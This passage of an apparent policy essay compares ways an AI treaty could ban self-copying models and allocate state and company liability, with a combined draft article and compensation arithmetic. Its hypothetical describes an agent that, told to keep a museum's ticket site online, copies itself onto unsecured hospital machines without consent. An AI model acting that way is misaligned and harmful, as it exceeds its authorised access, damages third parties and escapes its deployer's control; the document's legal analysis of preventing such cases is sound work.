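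*Treaty-Following AI* also mentions a much stricter option, in which a state would be responsible for any agent operating from its territory. This would extend the space model to behavior bans. Few governments are likely to accept it, because a government that can authorize a few dozen training runs still can't supervise every company that uses an agent.

### A model that copies itself across four states

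The division of duties depends heavily on the form of the ban, as a hypothetical case shows. The case involves four states that all belong to the treaty, and each has written the ban into its own law.

In March a company in state A finishes training a model that can copy itself to other machines. The company's tests and the regulator's both miss this ability. In May a software firm in state B obtains a copy of the model and sells it as an agent that maintains websites. In June a museum in state C tells the agent to keep its ticket site online over a holiday weekend. The agent predicts that the firm's servers will go offline for maintenance, finds some poorly secured machines at a hospital in state D and copies itself onto them. Repairs and canceled operations cost the hospital €12 million.

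The negotiators could have written the ban in any of three ways, with "approval" meaning the written consent of both the deployer and the owner of the machine:

- Capability clause: No one shall train or hold an AI system that can copy itself to another machine without approval.
- Behavior clause: No AI system shall copy itself to another machine without approval, and its deployer is in breach if it does.
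- Use clause: No one shall use an AI system for the purpose of copying it to another machine without approval.

Each clause also obliges the parties to prohibit and prevent breaches in their territory.

| | Capability clause | Behavior clause | Use clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in breach? | The company in A and the firm in B; read literally, the hospital in D too | The firm in B | Nobody; the museum would be if it had asked for the copying |
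| When? | March for the company, May for the firm, June for the hospital | June, when the first copy reaches D | Never; otherwise when the museum used the agent for that purpose |
| Which state answers? | A and B, if they did too little to prevent the breaches | B, if it did too little; D, if it learns of the copies and leaves them running | None; C, if it had ignored a known offender |
| By which legal route? | Failure to prevent a private breach | Failure to prevent a private breach | The same, or attribution if the museum is a state organ |
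| Who escapes? | The museum and state C; state A, if its tests were reasonable | The company, the museum and states A and C | Everyone |

The capability clause covers the company that created the danger, but it also absurdly puts the hospital in breach for "holding" a banned model after the agent copied itself there. Adding "knowingly" would fix this, but it would also excuse the company and the firm until they learned what the model could do. It would be better to exempt anyone whose machine received a copy without their consent. The hospital also gets no compensation under the clause, because the breach is training or holding the model, and the damage came later.

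The behavior clause applies to the event that hurt the hospital. But the copies in State D now run on machines the firm doesn't control, so the firm will argue that it is no longer their deployer. The agreement should therefore keep the original deployer responsible for every copy. State D is a victim, but once its officials know about the copies, it also has a duty to help stop them before they spread to a fifth state.

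The use clause does not cover any part of the incident, because the museum wanted to sell tickets and neither company used the model in order to copy it.

None of the three clauses alone makes a state responsible for the copying. States A and B are responsible only for their own lack of care, unless the treaty contains something like the space clause, in which case A would breach the capability ban even though its regulator had tested the model properly. If the museum were a state organ and the treaty had the clause on government agents, C would breach the behavior ban because one of its public bodies had instructed the agent.

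### A combined text

A treaty can use all three forms of the ban if it names a primary duty-bearer for each task and a fallback in case that party fails. The Liability Convention contains a precedent. If an international organization's spacecraft causes damage, the injured state must first claim from the organization, and can turn to its member states only if the organization has not paid within six months.

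A combined article on self-copying could read as follows:

1. **Training.** A developer shall not train or hold a system that can copy itself to another machine without approval, except under a license for testing. A developer that discovers this ability shall report it at once and remove the ability or destroy the model within 30 days. If the developer fails to do so, its host state shall do it.
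2. **Operation.** A deployer shall prevent any system it runs from copying itself without approval, and remains responsible for every copy. If the deployer has not stopped the copies within 24 hours, the state where the machines stand shall stop them, and the developer shall help.
3. **Use.** No one shall instruct a system to copy itself without approval. Each party shall make this a crime, and answers for such instructions by its public bodies as its own acts.
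4. **Compensation.** The deployer shall compensate the owner of the machines, whoever was at fault. If it has not paid in full within six months of an award, the state from which it operates shall pay the rest, up to €50 million per incident. Whoever has paid may recover from the developer, or failing that from its host state, in proportion to the developer's fault.
5. **Outside models.** No party shall allow the deployment of a model from a state outside the treaty until the treaty's inspectors have tested it.

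Suppose the firm in B has insurance for €5 million and no other assets. The hospital receives that sum first. Six months after the award, state B pays the remaining €7 million. A tribunal then finds that the developer's poor testing caused a third of the loss, so the developer repays state B €4 million. State B has still lost €3 million, which it can try to recover from the insolvent firm.

That loss gives B a reason to make its deployers buy more insurance. But the cap would leave victims largely uncompensated after a disaster that caused billions in damage. For dangers of that size, the first paragraph matters more than the fourth.

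### When two parties have the same duty

The article gives the developer and the deployer different tasks and sets deadlines that determine when a fallback party steps in. This reduces the risk, which critics could raise, that companies will pay twice for the same protection or each wait for the other to act. Whether both sets of precautions are worth their cost depends on how much harm they prevent, as the calculation for the freight agent showed.

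Some duplication would remain. If each state tested every model again, a developer might face dozens of inspections. Members could agree to accept one another's test results, which would save money but let one lax regulator approve a model for all of them. To prevent that, they might accept only results that the treaty's own inspectors have checked.

A citizen of one state who broke the ban in another could also face prosecution in both. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention creates the same overlap, and requires members to give each other legal assistance. An AI treaty should also specify who prosecutes first. The state where the offense took place is usually the better choice, because the evidence and witnesses are there.

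### When a state stays out

The consequences depend on which of the four states stays out. If A does, the treaty doesn't stop its company from training the model. Paragraph 5 still prohibits the firm in B from deploying it without a test. If the inspectors miss the ability, the hospital still receives its €12 million, but B can't claim anything from A under the treaty. B therefore has a strong reason to insist on careful testing.

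Members could also restrict what they sell to outsiders. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from exporting certain chemicals to non-members without assurances about their use. For AI, the obvious equivalent would be chips, which the MIRI draft already restricts.

The hospital is worse off if B stays out of the treaty, because the firm then has no duty to prevent the copying and B has no duty to pay, although the developer in A has still breached its own duty. The treaty could forbid developers from supplying model weights to deployers in non-member states, but this would not help once a developer had published the weights for anyone to download.

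If D stays out, the members have to decide whether to compensate its hospital. The Outer Space Treaty makes states liable only to other parties, and a similar rule would encourage D to join. Limiting the duty to stop the copies to members would be unwise, because copies left running in D could spread to everyone else. The developer and the deployer should help D whether or not it has joined.

C's absence matters least, because the museum did nothing wrong, and if it had, C could still have prosecuted it under domestic law.

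### Why governments may refuse to answer for companies

Chesterman recounts that states resisted a proposed international database of nuclear materials partly because they feared being held responsible if terrorists used their material. A register of AI training runs could meet the same resistance.

Space law is the best example of governments agreeing to answer for companies. The Soviet Union, which had at first wanted to ban private space activity, drafted most of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. The American delegate accepted it after changing "bodies corporate" to "entities", and according to two NASA lawyers quoted by Völkerrechtsblog, the debate on the first two sentences ended there. But governments carried out almost all spaceflight at the time, so the promise added little to their obligations. AI companies are already large and politically powerful, so their governments would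 take on a real burden from the first day.

The combined text makes that expense easier to accept. A state pays for a deployer only after the company has failed to pay and only up to a cap, and it has a right to recover some of the money. Negotiators could also let a state pay without admitting wrongdoing, as the Soviet Union did over Cosmos 954. Each government would gain a claim against the others in return, which might appeal to the United States and China if each worried about the other's laboratories.

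They may still refuse to let a tribunal decide how much they owe. Under the Liability Convention, a claims commission's award binds the two sides only if they have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. An AI treaty with the same rule would attract more members, but the hospital in D might wait years for its money, because the six months in paragraph 4 would begin only once B accepted an award.
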